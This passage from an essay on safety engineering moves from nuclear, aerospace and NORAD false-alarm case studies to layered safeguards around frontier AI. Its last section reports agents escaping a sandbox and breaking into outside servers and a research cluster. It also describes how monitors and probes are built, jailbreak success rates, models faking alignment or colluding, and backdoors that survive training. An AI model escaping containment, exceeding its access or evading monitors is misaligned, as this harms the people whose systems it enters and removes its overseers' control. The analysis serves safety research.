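There were other chances to catch the error. Arms Control Wonk (2007) recounts that the tow driver radioed the munitions control centre, which did not check the database that would have revealed the problem. A deputy maintenance chief noticed that the pylon number was wrong but did not report it, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). The bomber then stood overnight without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. The warheads had been missing for about 36 hours when a crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found them.

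The four checks were not independent, because every crew believed the missiles were harmless and so had the same reason not to look. Past changes had also made it easier to rely on someone else's check. Bomber units had stopped using a form on which each crew recorded the serial numbers and signed for the weapons as it took custody. A single sheet of paper had replaced the placards and orange cones around harmless pylons. The towing crew's instructions let it either check that a missile was safe or confirm that someone else had, and some airmen in other crews did not think that "verify" meant looking at the missile. Raaberg wrote that the squadron's staff "all assumed the other was doing their job", referring mainly to those who scheduled and supervised the work.

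The Defense Science Board found that the shortcuts had developed over years to save time, without approval from above the base, and that inspections had not detected them. This account is more convincing than the one given at a Pentagon briefing, where DoD (2007) called the flight an isolated incident caused by a limited number of airmen. Carelessness by a few individuals would not explain why so many people skipped their checks on the same missiles. An Air Force general told the Senate that about 25 people had failed in some duty.

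### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Organisations can also gradually become unsafe even when every required approval has been given. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the cold had stiffened the rubber rings sealing the joint.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings in the shuttle's booster joints, but engineers first found some in 1981. They analysed the damage, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the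 people involved mostly followed NASA's rules, and each decision seemed reasonable compared with the previous one.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the joints reached 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. They expected the joints to be at about 29°F. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and one complained that Thiokol was setting new launch criteria on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

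The engineers' case looked weak partly because their charts concentrated on flights with damaged rings, one of which had taken place at 75°F. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights. Rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was

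$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{24}{4}} = \frac{35}{10{,}626} \approx \frac{1}{300}$$

The main challenge to Vaughan, made by Charles Perrow in 1999, is that power explains the decision to launch better than culture does. Thiokol's engineers had not come to see the damage as normal. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned the company in writing six months earlier that people could die if the joint failed. The night before the launch, managers who wanted to satisfy a customer overruled the people who knew most about the seals. Vaughan replies that NASA's managers were applying their usual standard of numerical proof, which the engineers could not meet. Her theory explains well why the shuttle kept flying with damaged seals for more than four years. It explains that final night less well, because by then the engineers were asking to stop and had to prove that launching was unsafe.

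### Interlocks and controlled bypasses

An interlock blocks an action until a stated condition is met. After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers redesigned the control rods and put a display of the reserve in the control room. They also required two keys to bypass the emergency protection, which operators may no longer do while the reactor is at power.

The best evidence for hardware interlocks comes from two radiotherapy machines. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported in 1993 that the older Therac-20 had one of the same software errors. There the error only blew fuses, because separate circuits prevented the beam from firing in an unsafe state. The designers of the Therac-25 had left out such circuits and relied on software.

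People are tempted to defeat interlocks that often block legitimate work, so plants also need a proper way to bypass a safeguard. A good system requires a substitute protection, an end time, a record that the next shift will see, and approval from someone who does not benefit from the bypass. The approval rule applies equally to an AI agent that can weaken its own monitoring.

The time limit matters more than it may seem. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 1,000 demands, and demands come at random. Bypassing it for nine hours a year, as long as Chernobyl's emergency cooling was off during the grid delay, adds

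$$\frac{9}{8760} \approx 0.001$$

to its chance of failure on demand, which doubles it. If someone forgets to end the bypass for a month, the chance rises to about 8%.

Evidence for logging comes mostly from accidents in which the log failed. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, day workers removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Escaping gas exploded, and 167 people died. The platform had a permit system, but the paperwork for the valve never reached the people who needed it. At Minot, the Defense Science Board wanted signed transfers restored. Crews handling long-range missile warheads had kept signed transfers and had no comparable incident, though they also had fewer competing duties. More inspection does not always help. Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, reported that a follow-up review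 in 2011 found progress and remaining problems, and recommended fewer inspections.

### Who can stop the work, and when

INSAG-1 recommended giving a senior member of the operating staff complete authority over safety. That would have changed little at Chernobyl, because the most senior person in the control room had also written the test programme. Anyone with the authority to stop the work should, like the independent reviewers of nuclear weapons, have a budget and a career that do not depend on finishing it.

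The evidence for giving independent safety officials a veto is weaker than the argument for it. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators told NASA to set up an independent technical authority. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both declined to recommend launching *Discovery*. The administrator overruled them, and the shuttle returned safely. One safe flight does not prove that he was right, but the episode shows that independent officials can be overruled when they have no veto.

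Before work begins, when nobody has yet invested effort in finishing it, people can also agree on the conditions for stopping. Chernobyl's test plan could have required a shutdown review if the power left the planned range, and NASA could have set a minimum temperature for the joints months before the launch. Airlines already do this for landings. If an aircraft is too fast, too far above its descent path or badly aligned when it reaches a set height, the crew should climb away and try again. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation body, has found that crews continue about 97% of such approaches, nearly always landing safely. Setting a limit in advance does not stop crews from routinely violating it, so airlines have to check flight recordings to see whether crews obey it.

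## Whether adding safeguards can prevent accidents in complex systems

Engineers and regulators responded to most of the accidents described so far by adding safeguards such as another sensor, a position indicator or a second signature. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who advised the commission on Three Mile Island, thought that in some systems this would never be enough, because each addition also creates new ways to fail.

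### Perrow's argument

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow classifies systems by two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly affects others, with little slack between them. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because people know what will happen if the wall fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can last for weeks without affecting others. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

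Small failures happen in every system, and in a complex one several of them can combine into a situation that no designer foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before the operators have worked out what is wrong. Perrow thought that better management could not solve this, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need fixed drills and central command. He concluded that systems with both properties will occasionally have accidents however well everyone does their job. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. Where they could be catastrophic, as with nuclear power and nuclear weapons, he wanted society to give up the technology.

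A safeguard is itself a part that can interact with the others. A system of $n$ parts contains

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs of parts. With 100 parts there are 4,950 pairs, and ten added safeguards raise the number to 5,995, so 10% more parts bring 21% more pairs. Most pairs never affect each other, but designers have to find out which ones do. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that designers had added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

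In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept that extra devices can cause accidents, but they reject Perrow's conclusion. They argue that he considered only one remedy, redundancy, and that many better ones make a system simpler. Designers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or shape two plugs so that a technician cannot swap them. They can also limit harm without predicting its cause. Ships carry lifeboats even though nobody can list every way a ship might sink, and the weak links in nuclear weapons follow the same principle.

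This is a good answer to the claim that every safety measure adds complexity. It does not show that designers can simplify a large reactor enough to make catastrophe impossible. Dulac and colleagues let society decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

### Whether anyone can test the theory

Normal accident theory says that an accident will happen sooner or later. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons why this is hard to refute. No matter how long a system has run safely, it could still have an accident. Whether an accident counts as normal also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary, so two analysts can disagree about the same accident. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory to designers, because people keep building systems as if it were false.

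A weaker version of Perrow's theory is testable. Among plants of the same type, the more complex and tightly coupled ones should have more accidents per year of operation. Researchers would have to score each plant's complexity and coupling before looking at its accident record, whereas Perrow placed whole industries on his chart by judgment.

History suggests that accidents in complex systems can be foreseen. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that before disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger, people knew about the hazards and organisations did not act on them. Three Mile Island, the case Perrow started from, fits this account, since Bert Dunn of Babcock & Wilcox had described the operators' mistake in a memo 13 months earlier. Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were, because investigators seldom count similar memos that no accident followed.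 But Dunn's memo described an event that had already happened at another plant, and acting on it would have required only a new instruction to operators.

### High reliability organisations

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that ran dangerous operations with few accidents. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. The group studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the management of a power grid.

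Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, considered flight operations on aircraft carriers at sea the most extreme activity they studied. The carriers performed very well even though most of their crew were young and inexperienced, half their officers left each year, and they had to rebuild their working routines about every 18 months. The formal hierarchy was steep, but daily work was flexible, and even the lowest-ranking sailor could stop a landing. At least three people shared control of setting the arresting gear, which catches the aircraft as it lands.

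The Berkeley group found organisations that seemed to avoid Perrow's dilemma. These organisations kept a clear chain of command but trained people so thoroughly that staff on the spot could respond to a crisis without waiting for orders. Weick added that such organisations cannot risk learning by trial and error, so they learn from simulations and from stories about what might go wrong. The group also reported that leaders gave safety the same priority as performance, and that the organisations duplicated equipment and checks.

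Critics object that the group chose only organisations with good records and looked for what they had in common, so it could not show that these features had made them safe. The bomber wing at Minot also had repeated checks and a strict chain of command when it lost track of six warheads.

Even the organisations cited as successes may not be unusually safe. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any organisation still in business would meet this test. They argue that researchers should compare accident rates instead, and by that measure landing on an aircraft carrier is relatively dangerous.

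They also argue that these were not the kind of system Perrow had in mind. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and hand them from one sector to the next under fixed rules, which leaves time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a flight. La Porte and a colleague had themselves written that people in such organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". NASA's engineers never knew that much about the space shuttle, which flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems in a programme with a little over 4,000 critical components.

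This reasoning risks being circular, because if a good record is enough for analysts to call a system loosely coupled, no safe system can count as evidence against Perrow. But air traffic control also weakens his pessimism, because it is loosely coupled by design. Controllers could space aircraft more closely but choose not to. The aircraft carrier's flexible authority is also fail-safe by design, since a junior sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one.

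### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records of US nuclear forces. He chose a case that should have favoured the high reliability school, because the forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents, and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation.

The records contained many near misses, some of which began with a safeguard. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two.

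The 1968 crash at Thule in Greenland was a worse case. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar there so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a communication line had failed. The bomber that crashed was on this mission and carried four hydrogen bombs. If one had exploded near the base, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, while other sensors detected a nuclear explosion. This would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack, the kind of false alarm the flights were meant to prevent.

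Sagan argued in *Limits of safety* (1995) that added safety devices often brought hidden common-cause failures because the systems were complex, that tight coupling made failures spread, and that the organisations' narrow interests kept them from learning from near misses. He judged that the military had done worse than the public knew, though better than anyone should have expected.

La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because the Berkeley group had described how certain organisations worked and had never promised they would be accident-free. The evidence can also be read optimistically or pessimistically, since every near miss ended safely but some did so by luck. The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 are good cases for comparing these readings, because the records show what stopped each one.

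### The test scenario of November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed data from warning satellites and radars. It sent the results to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and to command centres at the Pentagon and in Maryland. These three recipients also received some data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles.

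On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a massive Soviet attack that was actually a scenario written to test the system. The same picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that earlier false warnings had been less convincing, whereas this one had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles.

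In *NORAD False Alarm*, White House aide Odom (1979) passed on a memo in which Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, described the response to President Carter. In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the direct feeds did not match the display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The radars were working normally and detected no missiles, and the satellites had not detected a launch. The Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference, one step below the conference that would bring in the president. Within six minutes of the first alarm, the participants concluded that there was no attack.

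Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off without the president on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because test software had somehow transferred its data to the live display and NORAD could not reproduce the fault. It also repeats a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, in which Odom phones Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 2,200 missiles, then calls back with the correction a minute before Brzezinski is due to wake the president. The story cannot be right as told, because the November warning came later in the morning in Washington. If the call took place,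 it fits the events of the following June better.

NORAD began warning everyone concerned before connecting test computers to the live system. It later built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

### The failed chip of June 1980

NORAD's computers sent messages to the other command posts day and night to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that a faulty chip had caused false alerts by replacing some of the zeros with twos.

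At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. When the display cleared, the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. Then SAC's display showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched ones.

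Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a Threat Assessment Conference, apparently to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level set off other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

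NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's crews started their engines again, even though NORAD was looking for exactly this error.

The 46-cent chip sat in the equipment that prepared outgoing messages, and NORAD's staff could not see what it was sending. Engineers later gave them a display of the outgoing messages and changed the line checks to a format with no space for missile numbers. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting the bombers.

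### Which theory the false warnings support

Perrow's theory explains how these alarms began. The line check was a sensible safeguard, but it meant that a fault in a cheap part could trigger a false warning of nuclear attack. The conference called to end the June alarm led to another aircraft taking off.

The theory is less good at explaining how the alarms ended, because redundancy stopped both of them. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars detect the missile itself. Their data reached SAC and the Pentagon by routes that bypassed NORAD's computers, so neither the test scenario nor the chip could affect those routes.

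Sagan doubted that this would always be enough. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, officers might have hesitated to dismiss the display. A coincidence of this kind was possible. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines for training, and one of them seemed at first to be heading for the United States. In the first half of that year, command posts held 69 conferences about possible threats to North America, one about every 2.6 days. If the detections came at random, the chance that one would fall within a given ten-minute false alarm was

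$$\frac{10}{2.6 \times 24 \times 60} \approx 0.003$$

or about one in 370. That is reassuring for a single alarm in peacetime. It is much less so for a crisis, when both sides move their forces and real detections become more frequent.

Sagan's point about learning has better support. After the November alarm, Brown assured Carter that the warning system was fundamentally sound, while Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained of "complacency". The chip failed seven months later, and NORAD then corrected both known faults. But about four years after the false warnings, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false events were still occurring.

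### When more guards make a plant less safe

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear plants. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that extra guards could make a plant less secure in three ways. First, the whole force could fail from a shared cause, because any added guard might help the attackers and disable it from inside. Second, guards may shirk because each expects the others to be watching. Third, managers who feel better protected may take greater risks, which Sagan called overcompensation. In the case of *Challenger*, Dulac and colleagues write that confidence in the backup O-ring helped persuade managers to launch in the cold, but the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second.

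Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model. One guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. If $e$ is the chance for each of $n$ guards, the force succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) showed that the results depend heavily on the assumed rate of shirking. The first column of results below follows Sagan's model. In the other two, each added guard reduces every guard's chance of success by 15% or 5% of its current value.

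| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Minus 15% each | Minus 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | over 99% |

In Sagan's version, a third guard slightly reduces effectiveness, and six guards are useless. With 5% shirking, each new guard helps. Bunn considers Sagan's version less plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not think that effectiveness falls to zero. But nobody had published data on how effectiveness actually changes as guards are added, and computer models cannot supply it. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* includes a simulation that supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it tests whether they are consistent more than whether they are true.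 Bunn proposed measuring the change in effectiveness in the mock attacks that US plants already stage.

Bunn also pointed out that each guard can be more effective in a larger force. Some guards at US plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might fight. It could also have enough people for a two-person rule. Against three attackers, one traitor would be disastrous in a force of five guards but would probably make little difference in a force of 20.

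Redundancy is therefore worth adding under certain conditions. Whatever disables the original must not also disable the backup, or the shared failures measured by the beta factor will cancel most of the benefit. People need separate duties, so that each can see when nobody else has done the job. The connection between the safeguards should be simple, and the failure of either one should be obvious, since a hidden failure leaves staff relying on a backup they no longer have. The organisation must also keep the safety it gains. If a second safeguard makes each operation ten times safer and managers respond by running ten times as many, the number of accidents stays the same. The separate sensor feeds of 1979 and 1980 met most of these conditions, but the line-check messages did not, because they used the same format and equipment as the real warnings.

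### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, a critic of the Swiss cheese model, thinks both schools are wrong to start by asking how to stop parts and people from failing, because many accidents happen when nothing has failed. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief signal that the software interpreted as a landing. The software shut down the engines, as it was designed to do on landing, and the spacecraft fell to the surface. The legs and the software both met their specifications, so a second copy of either would not have helped.

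Safety is a property of the whole system, so reliable parts, which do what their designers specified, do not guarantee it. Leveson's STAMP model treats an accident as a loss of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses commands using a model of the process's state, and if that model is wrong, the controller can give a harmful command even when no part has broken. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling because they misjudged the state of the reactor.

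### Working through STPA

Leveson turned the model into a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. An analyst names the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who controls what, asks how each command could be unsafe, and then looks for reasons a controller might give an unsafe command.

SAC's order to start the bombers' engines is a small example for STPA. The duty officer is the controller, the bomber force is the controlled process, and NORAD's display and the direct sensor feeds provide the feedback. The losses to prevent are the destruction of the bombers on the ground and an unintended nuclear war. In STPA, a command can be unsafe in four ways.

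| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | Missiles are coming, but the officer gives no order | The bombers never leave the ground |
| The controller gives a command that is unsafe | No missiles are coming, but the officer gives the order | The Soviet Union sees bombers preparing and readies its own forces |
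| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The officer gives the order before checking the direct feeds, or after the time to escape has passed | A false alarm spreads, or the bombers are lost |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Crews shut down while missiles are still coming, or stay ready after the alarm has proved false | The bombers are lost, or the tension continues |

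The analyst then asks why an officer might give the order when no missiles are coming. The display may show missiles that do not exist, perhaps because test data or a line check has reached it, or the officer's instructions may require the order on any indication of attack. These scenarios lead to three design requirements: a line check must not look like a warning, test data must not reach a live display, and the officer must compare two sources before giving the order. NORAD and SAC adopted all three after the alarms. The first row of the table limits how strict these requirements can be, because an officer who spends too long comparing sources may lose the bombers.

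It is easy to find the right scenarios once they have happened, but the example still shows how STPA differs from older methods. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the parts of a system, ask how each can fail and trace the consequences. They could have found the June fault by starting from the chip. In November the computer displayed the data it had received, so they would have had no failed part to start from.

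### How STPA compares with older methods

Leveson reports several comparisons in which STPA did better. In one, the Electric Power Research Institute had teams each apply a different method to the design of a real nuclear plant system. The system had already had an accident, which the teams did not know about, and only the STPA team found the scenario behind it. In another case, two analysts spent a few months applying STPA to the US missile defence system. They found so many ways it could launch an interceptor by mistake that the government delayed deployment for about six months to fix them.

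Independent results are more modest. In a 2019 paper, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to the same collision-avoidance system for cars. The two methods found mostly the same hazards, but each found some that the other missed. STPA was stronger on software, and FMEA was stronger on failing components.

The favourable and neutral comparisons cover only a few systems, and their results depend on the analysts' skill as well as the method. Nobody has measured whether finding more scenarios prevents more accidents. STPA gives no probabilities, so an engineer who has to show that a reactor or a weapon meets a numerical limit still needs fault trees and failure data, with their assumptions about independence.

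## The safeguards around deployed AI systems and the failures they share

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, also use several safeguards at once, and many of them call this defence in depth. They guard against two kinds of harm. A user may get a model's help with something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon, or the model may do something harmful that nobody asked for. Unrequested harm has become a greater concern as companies have turned models into AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools, with limited supervision.

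Many of the safeguards are AI models themselves, often from the same company as the model they guard, so their failures may not be independent.

### From training to account bans

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review for policymakers, describes safeguards at three stages: training a model, building it into a product, and tracking its use afterwards. The table lists the main safeguards and the consequence of losing each.

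| Safeguard | What it detects or prevents | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Detects nothing, but makes harmful answers and actions less likely | The other safeguards face a model that will readily do harm |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Dangerous requests and answers | Only the model's own refusals stand in a user's way, unless the service shuts down |
| Limits on permissions | Blocks actions outside an allowed set | A mistake can affect anything the agent can reach |
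| Monitors | Suspicious reasoning, tool use or actions | The agent works unobserved, unless its run stops |
| Human review | Plans, actions or alerts that a person judges to be wrong | The agent waits if it needs approval, and otherwise carries on |
| Action against accounts | Repeated misuse by one customer | An attacker can keep trying |

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the training process makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers also remove dangerous material from the training text and train models to resist simulated attacks. Bengio and colleagues note that the raters can be inconsistent or wrong, and that it is hard to find every dangerous document in such large collections of text. Safety training can't be switched off the way a filter can, but if a developer publishes a model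 for download, other people can undo some of it by training the model further.

Filters are usually classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses them against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and pays outsiders to look for weaknesses in them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company has built an automated system to do the same, and has met its goal of matching or outdoing all the paid outsiders together.

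Filters and training both have to withstand repeated attempts. For models released up to July 2025, developers reported that attackers who had ten tries at slipping a harmful instruction past a model's safeguards succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, the chance of success on each was

$$1-0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.067$$

so the safeguards held 93% of the time. An attacker with 50 tries would still succeed about 97% of the time, while one whom the developer banned after three tries would succeed only 19% of the time. Bans are therefore worth more than their place at the end of the list suggests. They help less if attackers can open new accounts, and not at all with a model that people run on their own computers.

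The most important limit on an agent's permissions is the sandbox, a closed computing environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can use. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that a program outside the model decide whether to allow each action. Low-risk actions could run automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones an independent check. The permission system would fail safe when the source of an instruction was unclear, because the program would refuse the action.

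OpenAI described its own monitors in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* explains that simple classifiers called probes first check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that, for sensitive work, another automated step compares the agent's transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

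OpenAI is still studying whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. If the probes always miss some behaviour, the chance that the sample includes at least one of $n$ cases is

$$1-0.95^n$$

which passes 50% at 14 cases and 90% at 45. The sample is a good way to discover a common fault in the probes but a poor way to stop a single disastrous action. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents skip the probes, and their activity goes straight to the AI reviewer.

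Developers rely on some layers more than others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company depends mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's behaviour. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. A deployed model needs wider access to do real work, so the company then relies more on the model's training and on controls in the product.

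### When one layer fails and the next is absent

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an internal research model. Agents running the model escaped their sandbox and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer does not intend) in the tests where the incident began, so those monitors could not detect the escape.

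OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test, because engineers had improved the monitors in response to that incident. Better evidence came in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation.

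Eighteen minutes is quick for an investigation, but software that can act many times a second can do a lot in that time. In September, OpenAI recommended that a high-priority alert automatically pause the affected training run as well as call a person, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key*. The delay from a needless pause is less serious than a late pause, which can let an agent into someone else's computers.

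### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

The July incident involved a missing layer, whereas Dung and Mai asked whether existing layers would fail together. They chose seven techniques for making models behave as people intend and seven conditions that might defeat them. For each of the 49 combinations, they marked the technique as vulnerable, not vulnerable or unclear, reasoning from published research rather than running experiments.

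The techniques include RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces some or all of RLHF's human raters with an AI model that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which may learn to do better than its supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge and training rewards the winner. Representation engineering finds the patterns of internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among AI assistants, and a stronger model then learns from the combined work. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

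| Condition | Vulnerable techniques |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety, such as weaker performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI (debate unclear) |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Models learn early to pretend that they share human goals | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
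| AI systems collude against their overseers | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Training on one narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave widely | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation take the fewest resources to use, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to a shared method, since all three adjust an already trained model using feedback on its output. A developer who adds RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation to RLHF therefore gains no protection against the five conditions that can defeat RLHF. Debate and representation engineering are a much better pair, because in the table they fail together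 only when good behaviour does not generalise. Although this is the best combination on paper, nobody has yet built debate into a leading model.

Some of these marks are uncertain even by the paper's own reasoning. In the preprint, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The text also describes poor generalisation as a key weakness of representation engineering, then later implies that deception is its only one. If the later statement were right, debate and representation engineering would share no weakness.

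A larger problem is that "vulnerable" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible. One technique might fail in 5% of the cases where the condition holds and another in 90%, yet both would have the same mark in the table. The table therefore doesn't provide the conditional probability that the product rule requires. The conditions may also occur together. A sudden jump in ability could make both deception and collusion more likely, so techniques with different marks could fail at the same time.

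Dung and Mai cite an experiment that gives their main conclusion some support. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave models a "backdoor" that made them misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. RLHF, further training on good examples, and training against attacks could all fail to remove it, even in combination. This result and the table give good reason to doubt that another round of feedback counts as a separate layer, but neither shows how likely a catastrophe is.

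Dung and Mai left filters, monitors, tests and permissions out of their analysis. When they published the final version in July 2026, they changed "safety mechanisms" in the title to "alignment mechanisms", which describes the paper's scope better. Nobody seems to have made a similar table for the layers around a deployed model, although those layers share some obvious weaknesses.

### Where the other layers depend on one another

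Monitors often come from the same family of models as the agents they watch. In March 2026 OpenAI was using its GPT-5.4 model to check its own coding agents' work, according to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. Using a capable model makes sense because a weak one might not follow what the agent is doing. But if a model and its monitor learned from the same data by the same methods, an argument that misleads the model may well mislead the monitor too. Knight and Leveson's students similarly made the same mistakes even though they worked independently.

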